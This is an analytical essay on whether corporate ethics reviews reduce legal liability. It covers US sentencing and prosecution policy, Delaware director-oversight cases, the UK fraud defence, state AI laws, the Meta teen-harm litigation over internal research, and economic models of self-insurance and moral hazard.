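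The number may be low for several reasons, and the count alone does not show which ones matter. Good programmes may prevent crimes. Prosecutors may spare companies that have good programmes, so those companies are never sentenced. Many of the companies that are sentenced may be too small to run a programme, and most of the others may have had poor ones. The Commission thinks that lacking an effective programme may contribute to being prosecuted. The record does not support treating the three points as a likely discount, but it is consistent with a larger reward before sentencing.

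A programme has one more use at sentencing, because the judge must put a company with 50 or more employees on probation if it has no effective programme by then.

### What prosecutors ask before they charge

Before a judge sets any fine, prosecutors decide whether to charge the company, settle with it or drop the case. They consider its compliance programme both at the time of the crime and at the time of their decision, so a company can still benefit from improving its programme after the harm.

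Federal prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Its three main questions are whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. Dozens of narrower questions fall under these. For example, prosecutors ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because its compliance staff objected, and how its spending on technology for finding business compares with its spending on technology for finding risks.

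The 2024 version added questions about AI. Prosecutors ask how the company judges the effect of new technologies on its ability to obey criminal law, and who is accountable for their use. They ask what controls keep an AI system reliable and within its intended purpose, and what standard of human decision-making the company measures the system against. They also ask how the company guards against deliberate or reckless misuse by its staff. At the clinic-software company, prosecutors would want to know whether anyone had compared the software's bills with the visits that took place, so an impact assessment that dealt only with waiting times would not help much.

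On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo repeatedly disclaims any new legal regime and that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. Under the guidance, companies should have rigorous controls to make sure their technology works as planned, find and fix problems quickly, and be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors. The memo gives AI companies more detail about how prosecutors will judge them, but does not require any company to run a review.

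Prosecutors answer these questions case by case, taking account of a company's size, industry and regulators. They use no points system, so a company cannot work out in advance how much its programme will help. But the possible reward is much larger than three points, because a company that is not charged pays no criminal fine.

A separate policy, which the department adopted in March 2026 for all its criminal divisions, is more predictable. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), prosecutors guarantee not to charge a company that fully discloses its misconduct, fully cooperates and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating factors. A company that cooperates and repairs the damage but misses another condition, perhaps because its report did not qualify as voluntary, can still get a non-prosecution agreement. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, these agreements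 cut the penalty by 50–75%, last less than three years and require no outside monitor.

None of this requires the company to have reviewed anything before the crime. A company can qualify whether its accountant finds the double billing by chance or its ethics office uncovers it. But a thorough review makes it more likely that the company will find a problem early enough to disclose it voluntarily.

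### Directors' duty to watch

Directors have their own reasons to want a review process, since they can be held liable for failing to oversee their company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its courts decide when these companies' directors are liable. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any money the directors or their insurers pay goes to the company.

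The leading case concerned Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them about legal compliance. He cited the sentencing guidelines, then five years old, as a reason a sensible board would want one. But he also wrote that directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and that this was perhaps the hardest claim in corporate law for a shareholder to win. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously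 ignored it.

For more than twenty years, almost any oversight system was enough to protect directors from claims that they had failed to oversee their company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside auditors and visits from government inspectors. According to the complaint, however, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must report problems to it. Managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them. The court reasoned that complying with food regulations did not show that the board had tried to oversee safety, which was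 central to the business of a company that made only ice cream.

The Delaware Court of Chancery took a similar view in the *Boeing* case (2021), which followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. The court let the main claim go ahead. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

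In both cases the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true when deciding whether the claims could proceed, so neither court found that the directors had failed. Since these decisions, even an excellent ethics office protects directors very little if its findings never reach them. Schuett's advice to give an ethics board a direct line to the directors would therefore serve the directors' legal interests as well as give the reviewers more influence.

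A board that set up sensible reporting on its main risks, read the reports and responded to warnings would probably defeat a claim even if the system failed to prevent a disaster. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable under their duty of oversight for merely allowing the company to take a bad business risk. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the court rejected a claim that the bank's directors should have seen the subprime mortgage crisis coming. Directors therefore face much less legal risk from a lawful feature that treats some patients badly than from the double billing.

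### A complete defence in Britain

American companies are generally liable for crimes their employees commit on the job, and even an excellent compliance programme is not a defence. British law on fraud works differently. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The offence has been in force since 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine, and prosecutors need not show that any director knew about the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

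The organisation has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures when the fraud took place, or that in the circumstances it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published guidance on reasonable procedures in 2024. It covers commitment from senior managers, an assessment of fraud risks, proportionate prevention measures, checks on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring. The guidance leaves the choice of measures to the company, but it warns that a court will rarely think it reasonable not to have done even a risk assessment.

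If the clinic-software company were British and large enough, its lawyers would need to show that someone had considered how staff might use the software to overcharge and had set up proportionate controls. Ethics reviews about patient fairness would be irrelevant. If the controls were reasonable but the product team evaded them, the company would be acquitted, regardless of how much the insurers had lost.

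The Bribery Act 2010 has a similar offence, with a defence of "adequate procedures", and a case under it suggests that juries may not accept general good intentions. In *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees argued that policies on honest conduct and several sign-offs on payments were enough for a business of its size. The jury convicted it, even though it had reported the bribes to the police itself. One jury cannot settle what "reasonable" means in a different statute, but the firm's mistake would be easy to repeat, because it had real controls that nobody had designed to prevent bribery.

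### AI laws in the United States

Texas has the AI law that rewards internal review most directly. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers itself in certain ways, such as through user complaints, testing (including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults) or an internal review process. Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised AI risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that finds the violation through testing does not have to meet this condition.

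A company can use this defence only if its review found the violation. The clause does not expressly require the company to fix what it found. A company could read it as protection for knowing about a violation and continuing anyway, although a court might well reject that reading. Another part of the law encourages companies to correct violations. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company corrects the violation in that time and explains in writing how it did so.

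The defence gives a company limited protection, because the law prohibits little of what an ethics office would normally find. Most of the prohibitions concern deliberate acts, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Treating one group worse in practice is not by itself enough to prove an intent to discriminate. The double-booking rule would almost certainly be lawful in Texas, since nobody designed it to hurt anyone and lacking a car is not a protected characteristic. Review could matter if a manager had secretly tuned the software to give patients of a particular national origin the worst slots, and the ethics office discovered it. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot correct is between $80,000 and $200,000, and a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. These sums would hurt a large company only if the violations were numerous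 or lasted a long time.

Colorado came close to offering a broader reward with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs or health care, did not discriminate. A company that ran a risk-management programme, assessed the impact of its systems and met the act's other duties would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. It would also have had a defence if it found and cured a violation through internal review while following a recognised framework. The act would have covered unintended discrimination too, which ethical reviewers are much more likely to encounter than the intentional kind.

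The Colorado AI Act never came into force. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about over-regulation and to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, so Colorado companies will no longer have a statutory reason to assess a system's effects before they use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes what remains as transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence a consequential decision. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

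California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers of the most powerful models, and they require a review process but offer companies little in return. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns. A company that breaks the law, including by not following its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

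SB 53 has no equivalent of the Texas defence, so it does not treat a developer more leniently for a thorough review if its model causes a disaster. But the duty to follow the published framework gives reviewers some leverage. If a developer promises in its framework to conduct a review before each launch and an executive wants to skip one, a reviewer can point out that skipping it is illegal. The law leaves developers considerable freedom to avoid this constraint by promising little.

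New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. An outside auditor is better placed than a regulator reading a published document to notice that a review exists only on paper. However, the Illinois law gives companies no benefit for a good audit beyond avoiding the consequences of a bad one.

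### Rewards for existing and rewards for working

The laws differ less in whether they want working reviews than in what a company must prove.

| Source of the reward | What the company or its directors gain | What they must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US sentencing guidelines | Three points off the culpability score | A programme that generally works, though it missed this crime |
| US prosecutors' criteria | Possibly no charge | Design, resources and results, as prosecutors judge them |
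| US disclosure policy | No charge, or a reduced penalty | Disclosure, cooperation and repair; no earlier review needed |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Dismissal of claims against directors | A good-faith attempt at a system that reaches the board, and a response to its warnings |
| UK fraud offence | Acquittal | Procedures that were reasonable for the risk, even though they failed |
| Texas AI law | No liability | A review or test that found the violation; for a review, a recognised framework too |
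| Colorado's 2026 law | Nothing for reviewing | Not applicable |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nothing beyond avoiding penalties | A published framework; in Illinois, an outside audit too |

No company gets these benefits merely by having a code of ethics. The Delaware duty comes closest to rewarding a company just for having a process, since directors who set up a sensible reporting system and do not ignore it are safe even if it misses a disaster. The British defence is somewhat more demanding because the procedures must fit the particular risk, but a jury can still acquit a company whose procedures failed to prevent the offence. California and New York mainly require developers to have a process and follow it, and they penalize developers that lack one without promising leniency to those that have a good one.

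US prosecutors come closest to rewarding a process that works, because they can ask which deals it stopped. They also have the most discretion, and a company cannot appeal their decision. Very few companies have met the high standard in the sentencing guidelines, which suggests either that judges apply it strictly or that cases with good programmes rarely reach them. In Texas, a review that catches no violation gives the company no protection, but one that catches a violation late, after it has harmed people, may protect the company completely.

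Where the law does reward results, it mostly rewards finding an offence that has already happened. If the ethics office had noticed the double billing before launch and made the team remove it, there would have been no offence and so no credit to claim. The company would have been better off than with any discount in the table, but only because it avoided the crime. The rule about patients without cars was never a crime, so the law doesn't reward the company if the office gets the rule changed, and in most of these places it doesn't penalise the company if the office lets the rule through.

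## How a review can add to a company's liability

A company that looks for problems may uncover violations that the government would otherwise have missed, and it may put in writing a warning that a plaintiff's lawyer later reads to a jury. A review intended as a hedge may therefore increase the company's losses.

### When monitoring costs more than it saves

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that American law can punish a company for policing its own staff, because the company stays liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also produces reports and witnesses that help the government discover the rest. If the second effect is larger, a company that cares only about money will monitor too little.

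Suppose a company's staff commit 100 violations a year, the government detects 10% of them, and the fine is $10 million each. The company's expected fines are $100 million a year. If it starts monitoring, violations fall to 80 but the chance of detection doubles to 20%. The government now catches 16 violations, and expected fines rise to $160 million. Monitoring prevents 20 violations but leaves the company $60 million worse off, even before it pays the people who do the monitoring.

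Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive. At $20 million per violation, the company expects to pay $200 million without monitoring and $320 million with it, a difference of $120 million. A discount for monitoring works better. If companies that monitor pay half the original fine, the expected cost is $80 million, compared with $100 million for not monitoring. Any discount above 37.5% would bring the fines below $100 million, though the company would need a larger one to cover its monitoring costs.

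The company also has to believe it will get the discount. If it thinks it has an even chance of paying half, it expects to pay $120 million and is better off not monitoring. It would have to be more than 75% sure of the discount for monitoring to be worthwhile. The federal sentencing credit would be large enough, at 60% for a company with no other adjustments, but courts have almost never granted it.

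*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability, under which a company pays regardless of its precautions, with rules that reduce liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report wrongdoing. It favours combining the two, because a company that owes nothing once it has a programme has little reason to make the programme work. According to *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022), the government must also be able to detect offences reliably for the law to deter people, whether through punishment or social disapproval.

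The doubled detection rate is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If monitoring raised the chance of detection only from 10% to 12%, the company's expected fines would fall to $96 million. Arlen's argument fits the clinic-software company's double billing well, because the ethics office might create the evidence that convicts the company. It doesn't fit the rule that makes patients without cars wait longest, because that rule exposes the company to a private lawsuit rather than a government fine.

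### A warning as proof of knowledge

Suppose a patient with an infected foot goes home untreated after three double-booked appointments and later loses the foot. He sues the software company for negligence and has to show that it could have foreseen this kind of harm. In a process called discovery, each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents the other requests before trial. His lawyer finds an email from the ethics office warning that the same patients will do most of the waiting and that some will leave without treatment. The email makes his case much easier to prove. It may also increase what he wins, because juries can add punitive damages when a company knowingly ignored a danger.

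If the company had responded to the email by limiting double-booking and testing the limit, the same email would help its defence, because it would be the first entry in a record of the company noticing a risk and reducing it.

In the invented example, the clinic feature had a one in ten chance of losing the company $20 million, so the expected loss was $2 million. If writing down a warning and acting on it halved both the chance of harm and the size of the loss, the expected loss would fall to $0.5 million. If the company wrote down the warning and launched anyway, the chance would stay at one in ten, but punitive damages might double the loss to $40 million, making the expected loss $4 million. On these figures, a company that acts on fewer than four in seven warnings would lose less money if it never asked for them.

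### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta's internal research on teenagers has become evidence against it in several lawsuits. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had joined Instagram at 11 sued Meta and Google over her depression and anxiety. Her lawyers showed the jury Meta documents about attracting young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). One document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, Instagram brought 11-year-olds back at four times the rate of rival apps, although its minimum age is 13. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total.

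The companies answered that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to records of abuse at the woman's home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

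The documents about tweens and 11-year-olds concern growth, so a company without an ethics office could still write them. The New Mexico case depended more on internal warnings. The state alleged that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A judge then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people's mental health. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking select documents", according to the legal news service MLex.

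State attorneys general took Meta to trial in federal court in California on 18 August, and the trial ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and change how its apps treat teenagers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The privacy campaign group EPIC says the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications. Thousands of cases by families and school districts continue, and in October Meta settled with a teenager in the middle of her trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports.

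Nobody can tell how much smaller these sums would have been without the documents. The settlement is not a finding of fault, and Meta had other reasons to settle, including the number of plaintiffs. But in New Mexico the warnings were damaging largely because the state could compare them with the company's public assurances. A company that had published its findings, or acted on them, would have been much harder to accuse of deception.

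### When lawyers advise the researchers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a drug company withhold employees' answers to its lawyers' questions about payments to foreign officials, but investigators could still ask the employees about the payments directly. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client who uses the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud loses the privilege.

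The D.C. Superior Court considered that exception in a dispute over four Meta documents. Meta had handed them to the District of Columbia, which was suing it over harm to teenagers, and then demanded them back as privileged. They were communications between researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. The court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers see.

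On 23 October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had actually done so. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, and the District's appeals court declined to intervene in July. That court asked only whether the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports, so it did not endorse everything she wrote.

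A federal court in California examined the same four documents and let Meta keep its lawyers' advice confidential. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the decision. Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or altering evidence. The court agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence is not protected, but it found that nobody had destroyed anything, because Meta still had the earlier versions of its study documents and slides. It ordered Meta to produce them, so the plaintiffs could compare the versions and tell the jury what had changed.

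That solution protects plaintiffs better than it protects teenagers. The slides changed after the lawyers suggested several edits. An archived copy of the old version may help a plaintiff years later, but an executive deciding about a product now sees only the new one.

Business groups replied that lawyers give such advice all the time. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta's appeal, cites a guide for company lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". Lawyers tell employees to mark guesses as guesses and not to write legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". The Chamber argued that if courts treat such advice as obscuring liability, companies will lose the privilege for nearly all advice about reducing legal risk.

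The Chamber is right that some of this editing makes a document more accurate. An ethics owner who writes that a feature "will injure patients" when she means it might has made a mistake that a lawyer should correct. But a lawyer can also get her to write that "waiting times may vary" when she has found that the poorest patients wait longest. The lawyer's client is the company, so he has no duty to make sure the manager understands the harm.

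### Why a privileged review makes a poor hedge

A company could respond by putting its lawyers in charge of every review, but courts may not accept that the reviews are privileged. In August 2026 the judge in the federal trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to decide whether a former Meta researcher could testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she considered lawyers' comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which is not privileged. A witness could also describe what a report contained before a lawyer had it changed, even if the lawyer's instruction was privileged. She did protect one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a state judge in Los Angeles ruled more favorably for Meta,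 finding that the privilege covers advice on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Ethical review is especially hard to keep privileged under the stricter federal approach, because most of what a reviewer writes concerns fairness and harm, not law. Copying a lawyer on the email does not turn it into legal advice. Claiming privilege too broadly is also risky. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the federal litigation said Meta had dropped its privilege claims on more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline for gathering facts, and that they planned to ask for penalties.

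Where the privilege does hold, the company cannot easily use the review to defend itself. A court will not let a party reveal the helpful part of a privileged discussion and withhold the rest, because that would mislead the other side. If the clinic-software company wants to tell a jury that its reviewers studied waiting times carefully, it will probably have to show the jury their warnings too. A company often has to decide whether to keep a review secret or use it as proof of care before it knows what the review will find.

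### Hospitals and aviation

In a few fields, lawmakers have decided that people will admit mistakes only if nobody can use the admissions against them. When a patient dies unexpectedly, a committee of the hospital's doctors may review what their colleagues did, which is called peer review. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington refused to give a dead patient's estate the minutes of such meetings, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their remarks might be used in a malpractice suit. Nearly every American state now protects peer review by law. A federal law of 2005 also protects information that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns.

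Peer-review secrecy makes it harder for injured patients to learn what went wrong. They can still get their own medical records, question the staff and hire an expert, but they usually can't see the hospital's account, which may be the best explanation anyone has. Florida's voters thought this was unfair, and in 2004 they amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of a hospital's medical errors, including records that peer-review law had kept secret.

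Aviation protects people who report safety problems, but it keeps less secret about accidents than hospitals do. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding a similar instruction, but their warning had not reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, does not use the reports to punish anyone, and a pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, so a passenger hurt in a crash loses much less access to evidence than a patient whose hospital has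 investigated his injury in private.

Both schemes send at least some of what people admit to an outside body that can warn others. A privilege for corporate ethics reviews would not do this by itself, so the clinic-software company could use it to hide a warning about waiting times from patients, other clinics and companies making the same mistake. The state privileges for environmental audits that Arlen and Kraakman mention are the closest existing model for companies. These laws generally withdraw the protection if the company doesn't promptly correct the violations it finds, and a privilege for ethical review would need at least that condition.

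### Choosing how to look

A company that does no ethical review has no warnings from one to hand over. This is a real advantage in a single lawsuit, but only a partial one. Courts often ask what a company should have known, so ignorance may be no defence, and directors who make no effort to learn about serious legal risks can be liable themselves. Software records can also reveal problems that nobody reviewed. Lu (2026), in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?*, describes a European bank whose monitoring program found that a new credit model was rejecting more applicants from poorer and more diverse neighbourhoods, even after allowing for income and credit history. The bank's lending data would have contained this pattern whether or not anyone had looked. Similarly, a plaintiff's expert could use the clinic software's booking log to work out who had waited longest, and the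 company would first learn of it in court.

An oral review can catch a bad feature, as it did when the senior engineer objected over lunch to double-booking. But a company may find it hard to keep conversations off paper. The four Meta documents became evidence because researchers wrote to one another about what the lawyers had advised. Lawyers can also question employees under oath about a conversation. A company loses more than it gains by keeping reviews oral, because a reviewer who can't write anything down will struggle to take her objection to the directors, and the next product team won't know she made it.

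Privilege makes the most sense for a narrow legal question. If the ethics office finds the double billing, it should call a lawyer immediately, and the lawyer's advice on whether and how to confess deserves protection. The waiting-time study doesn't need a lawyer in charge. Lawyers who control such a study can limit who sees it, and the engineers who could change the booking rule may need it most.

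Looking openly means writing the findings in plain words, telling the people who can act on them, and recording what the company did in response. Of the four methods, it gives a plaintiff the most written material, but it is also the only one that leaves the company with usable evidence of care. With the invented clinic figures, it saves money only if the company acts on enough of the warnings. A company can benefit without accepting every objection. If it decides that a risk is small, it can write down why, and a jury may forgive a mistaken reason more easily than no recorded reason.

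The main difficulty is that the people who decide how to handle a warning may not face the consequences. A product manager who ignores a warning gets the credit for launching on time, and any lawsuit may come after she has left. Lu reports that, in a survey of 533 people who work with AI, respondents often noticed problems early but dealt with them informally instead of raising them. To look for problems openly without adding to its liability, a company needs someone who reads every unanswered warning before launch and can delay the launch until each one is answered.

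## In what sense review is insurance, and whether it invites carelessness

A company that calls its ethical review a form of insurance could mean three different things, which the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). A homeowner worried about fire can buy a policy so that an insurer pays if the house burns down (market insurance), install sprinklers to limit the damage (self-insurance), or replace old wiring to make a fire less likely (self-protection). Many precautions serve more than one of these purposes. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, *Prevention and precaution*, gives the example of good brakes, which make a crash both less likely and less severe.

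An ethics office is not market insurance, because nobody outside the company promises to pay anything. When a reviewer at the clinic-software company gets the double-booking rule changed, that is self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. When a court is lenient because of her dated file, that is self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. The check is mostly self-protection and the hedge mostly self-insurance, but there are exceptions. If she insists on a trial at one clinic before a national launch, a mistake may be just as likely, but it will hurt two hundred patients instead of two hundred thousand. That check is also self-insurance, and unlike a well-kept file, it helps the patients as much as the company.

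### What each kind of review is worth

Suppose a company faces a 4% chance each year of a scandal that would cost it $200 million, so its expected loss is $8 million a year. An ethics office costs $2 million a year. If the office works as both a check and a hedge, it lowers the chance of a scandal to 3% and the cost of one to $120 million.

| What the review achieves | Chance of a scandal | Cost of a scandal | Expected loss per year | Saving | Saving minus the $2 million for the office |
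| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 4% | $200 million | $8.0 million | – | – |
| Smaller cost only (cosmetic) | 4% | $120 million | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Smaller chance only (preventive) | 3% | $200 million | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Both | 3% | $120 million | $3.6 million | $4.4 million | $2.4 million |

A cosmetic review, which prevents no scandals but still gets credit, earns the company $1.2 million a year, while one that prevents a quarter of all scandals but gets no credit only breaks even. A review that prevents scandals and gets credit is the best buy, as long as it costs no more than the cosmetic one.

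The two savings come to $5.2 million separately but only $4.4 million together, though. Taking one percentage point off the chance of a scandal is worth $2 million when a scandal costs $200 million, but only $1.2 million when it costs $120 million. So a company that already has a good file has 40% less reason to pay for prevention. Suppose it could buy the two parts separately, and the power to stop launches cost $1.5 million a year, including the sales lost to delays. Only a company without a file would buy that power. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else, or some protection, will absorb the loss, and it can happen without an insurance company.

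If each scandal in the table also did $300 million of harm to patients that the company never had to pay for, the preventive review would be worth another $3 million a year to patients, and the cosmetic review would be worth nothing to them.

Risk-averse directors have a further reason to want the file. In a year with a scandal, a company with no review loses $200 million. It loses $202 million with the purely preventive review, because it has also paid the reviewers, and $122 million with the cosmetic one. This is roughly why, as Courbage and colleagues report, more risk-averse people always buy more self-insurance in the standard model but do not always buy more self-protection. When the chance of a loss is as small as 4%, however, risk aversion usually increases spending on prevention too, so a risk-averse board would probably pay for the preventive review even though it only breaks even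 on average.

The result about self-insurance also assumes that it works. If a judge disregards the file, the company could have to pay for both the review and the full $200 million. Economists who added this doubt to the model found that more cautious people may then buy less self-insurance. The file is even riskier if a jury might read it as proof that the company knew about the danger.

### Does a good reputation reduce the bill?

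The hypothetical $80 million reduction in the cost of a scandal could come partly from goodwill. In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested whether a company with a record of good works loses less when it gets into trouble, using share price reactions to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They found what they called an "insurance-like" benefit from activities aimed at society at large, but not from those aimed at trading partners such as customers and suppliers.

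That finding is awkward for an ethics office, because much of its work is about treating customers properly. On these results, the clinic-software company might protect its share price better by giving money to a children's charity than by making its product fairer to the clinics that buy it. The patients are harder to classify, since the software affects them but they are not the company's customers. The study measured investors' reactions, so it offers little evidence about what courts or regulators would do.

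Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied fines instead, using 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which the US government pursued American companies for bribing foreign officials. Nearly all such cases end in a negotiated settlement. A rating agency scored the companies on about 60 indicators of social responsibility, adding a point for each strength, such as giving more than 1.5% of pre-tax profits to charity, and subtracting one for each concern. After adjusting for each company's revenue from its bribes, they found that one extra point was associated with a sanction about 30%, or $6.6 million, lower.

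Better-rated companies might have paid less outrageous bribes, in ways that the case files do not record. To deal with this, the researchers used something that affects a company's score but not its bribes, the length of the legal code in its home state, measured in kilobytes. Companies in states with more law for their population have higher scores, but those laws have little to do with what a subsidiary does in China or Iraq. Using only the differences in scores that the legal codes predict, the researchers estimated that one more point on the score cut the sanction by 65%, or $14.3 million.

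The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The second estimate is more than twice the first, which Hong and colleagues attribute to noise in the ratings as a measure of reputation. The rating method changed after 2009, so they used 2009 scores for every later settlement, even when the scores were years out of date. Companies in heavily regulated states might also have more experienced lawyers, who could negotiate lower fines whatever the company's reputation. However, the researchers found little sign that the length of the legal code was related to the size of the bribes, to whether the company reported itself, or to the number of prosecutors on the case.

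They suggest that a good reputation helps because of the halo effect, the tendency to judge someone well in one respect because they look good in another. A jury may go easier on an admired company, and prosecutors who expect that will settle for less. Prosecutors may also give the company the benefit of the doubt. They cite Cohen and Gurun (2018), who found that companies awaiting a jury trial direct advertising and good works at the area where the jurors are likely to live. That spending comes after the alleged wrong, so it cannot have prevented the wrong.

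Neither study measured ethical review, and a company's rating may partly reflect real care. The companies in the bribery cases had an average score of about −1, compared with 0.1 for all rated companies. Better-rated companies may bribe less, or prosecutors may be less inclined to pursue them. But if the estimates are roughly right, a company can receive a lighter punishment for virtues unrelated to the offence.

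### Laufer's argument that compliance makes companies careless

Laufer's 1999 article, the one that described compliance as having an insurance function, took the comparison further than most people who use it. Home insurance can make a homeowner careless about his wiring, and Laufer thought that a compliance programme could do the same to a company. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. American law holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit at work, but prosecutors and judges go easier on a company that has a compliance programme.
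2. Prosecutors and judges have no agreed way to tell whether a programme works.
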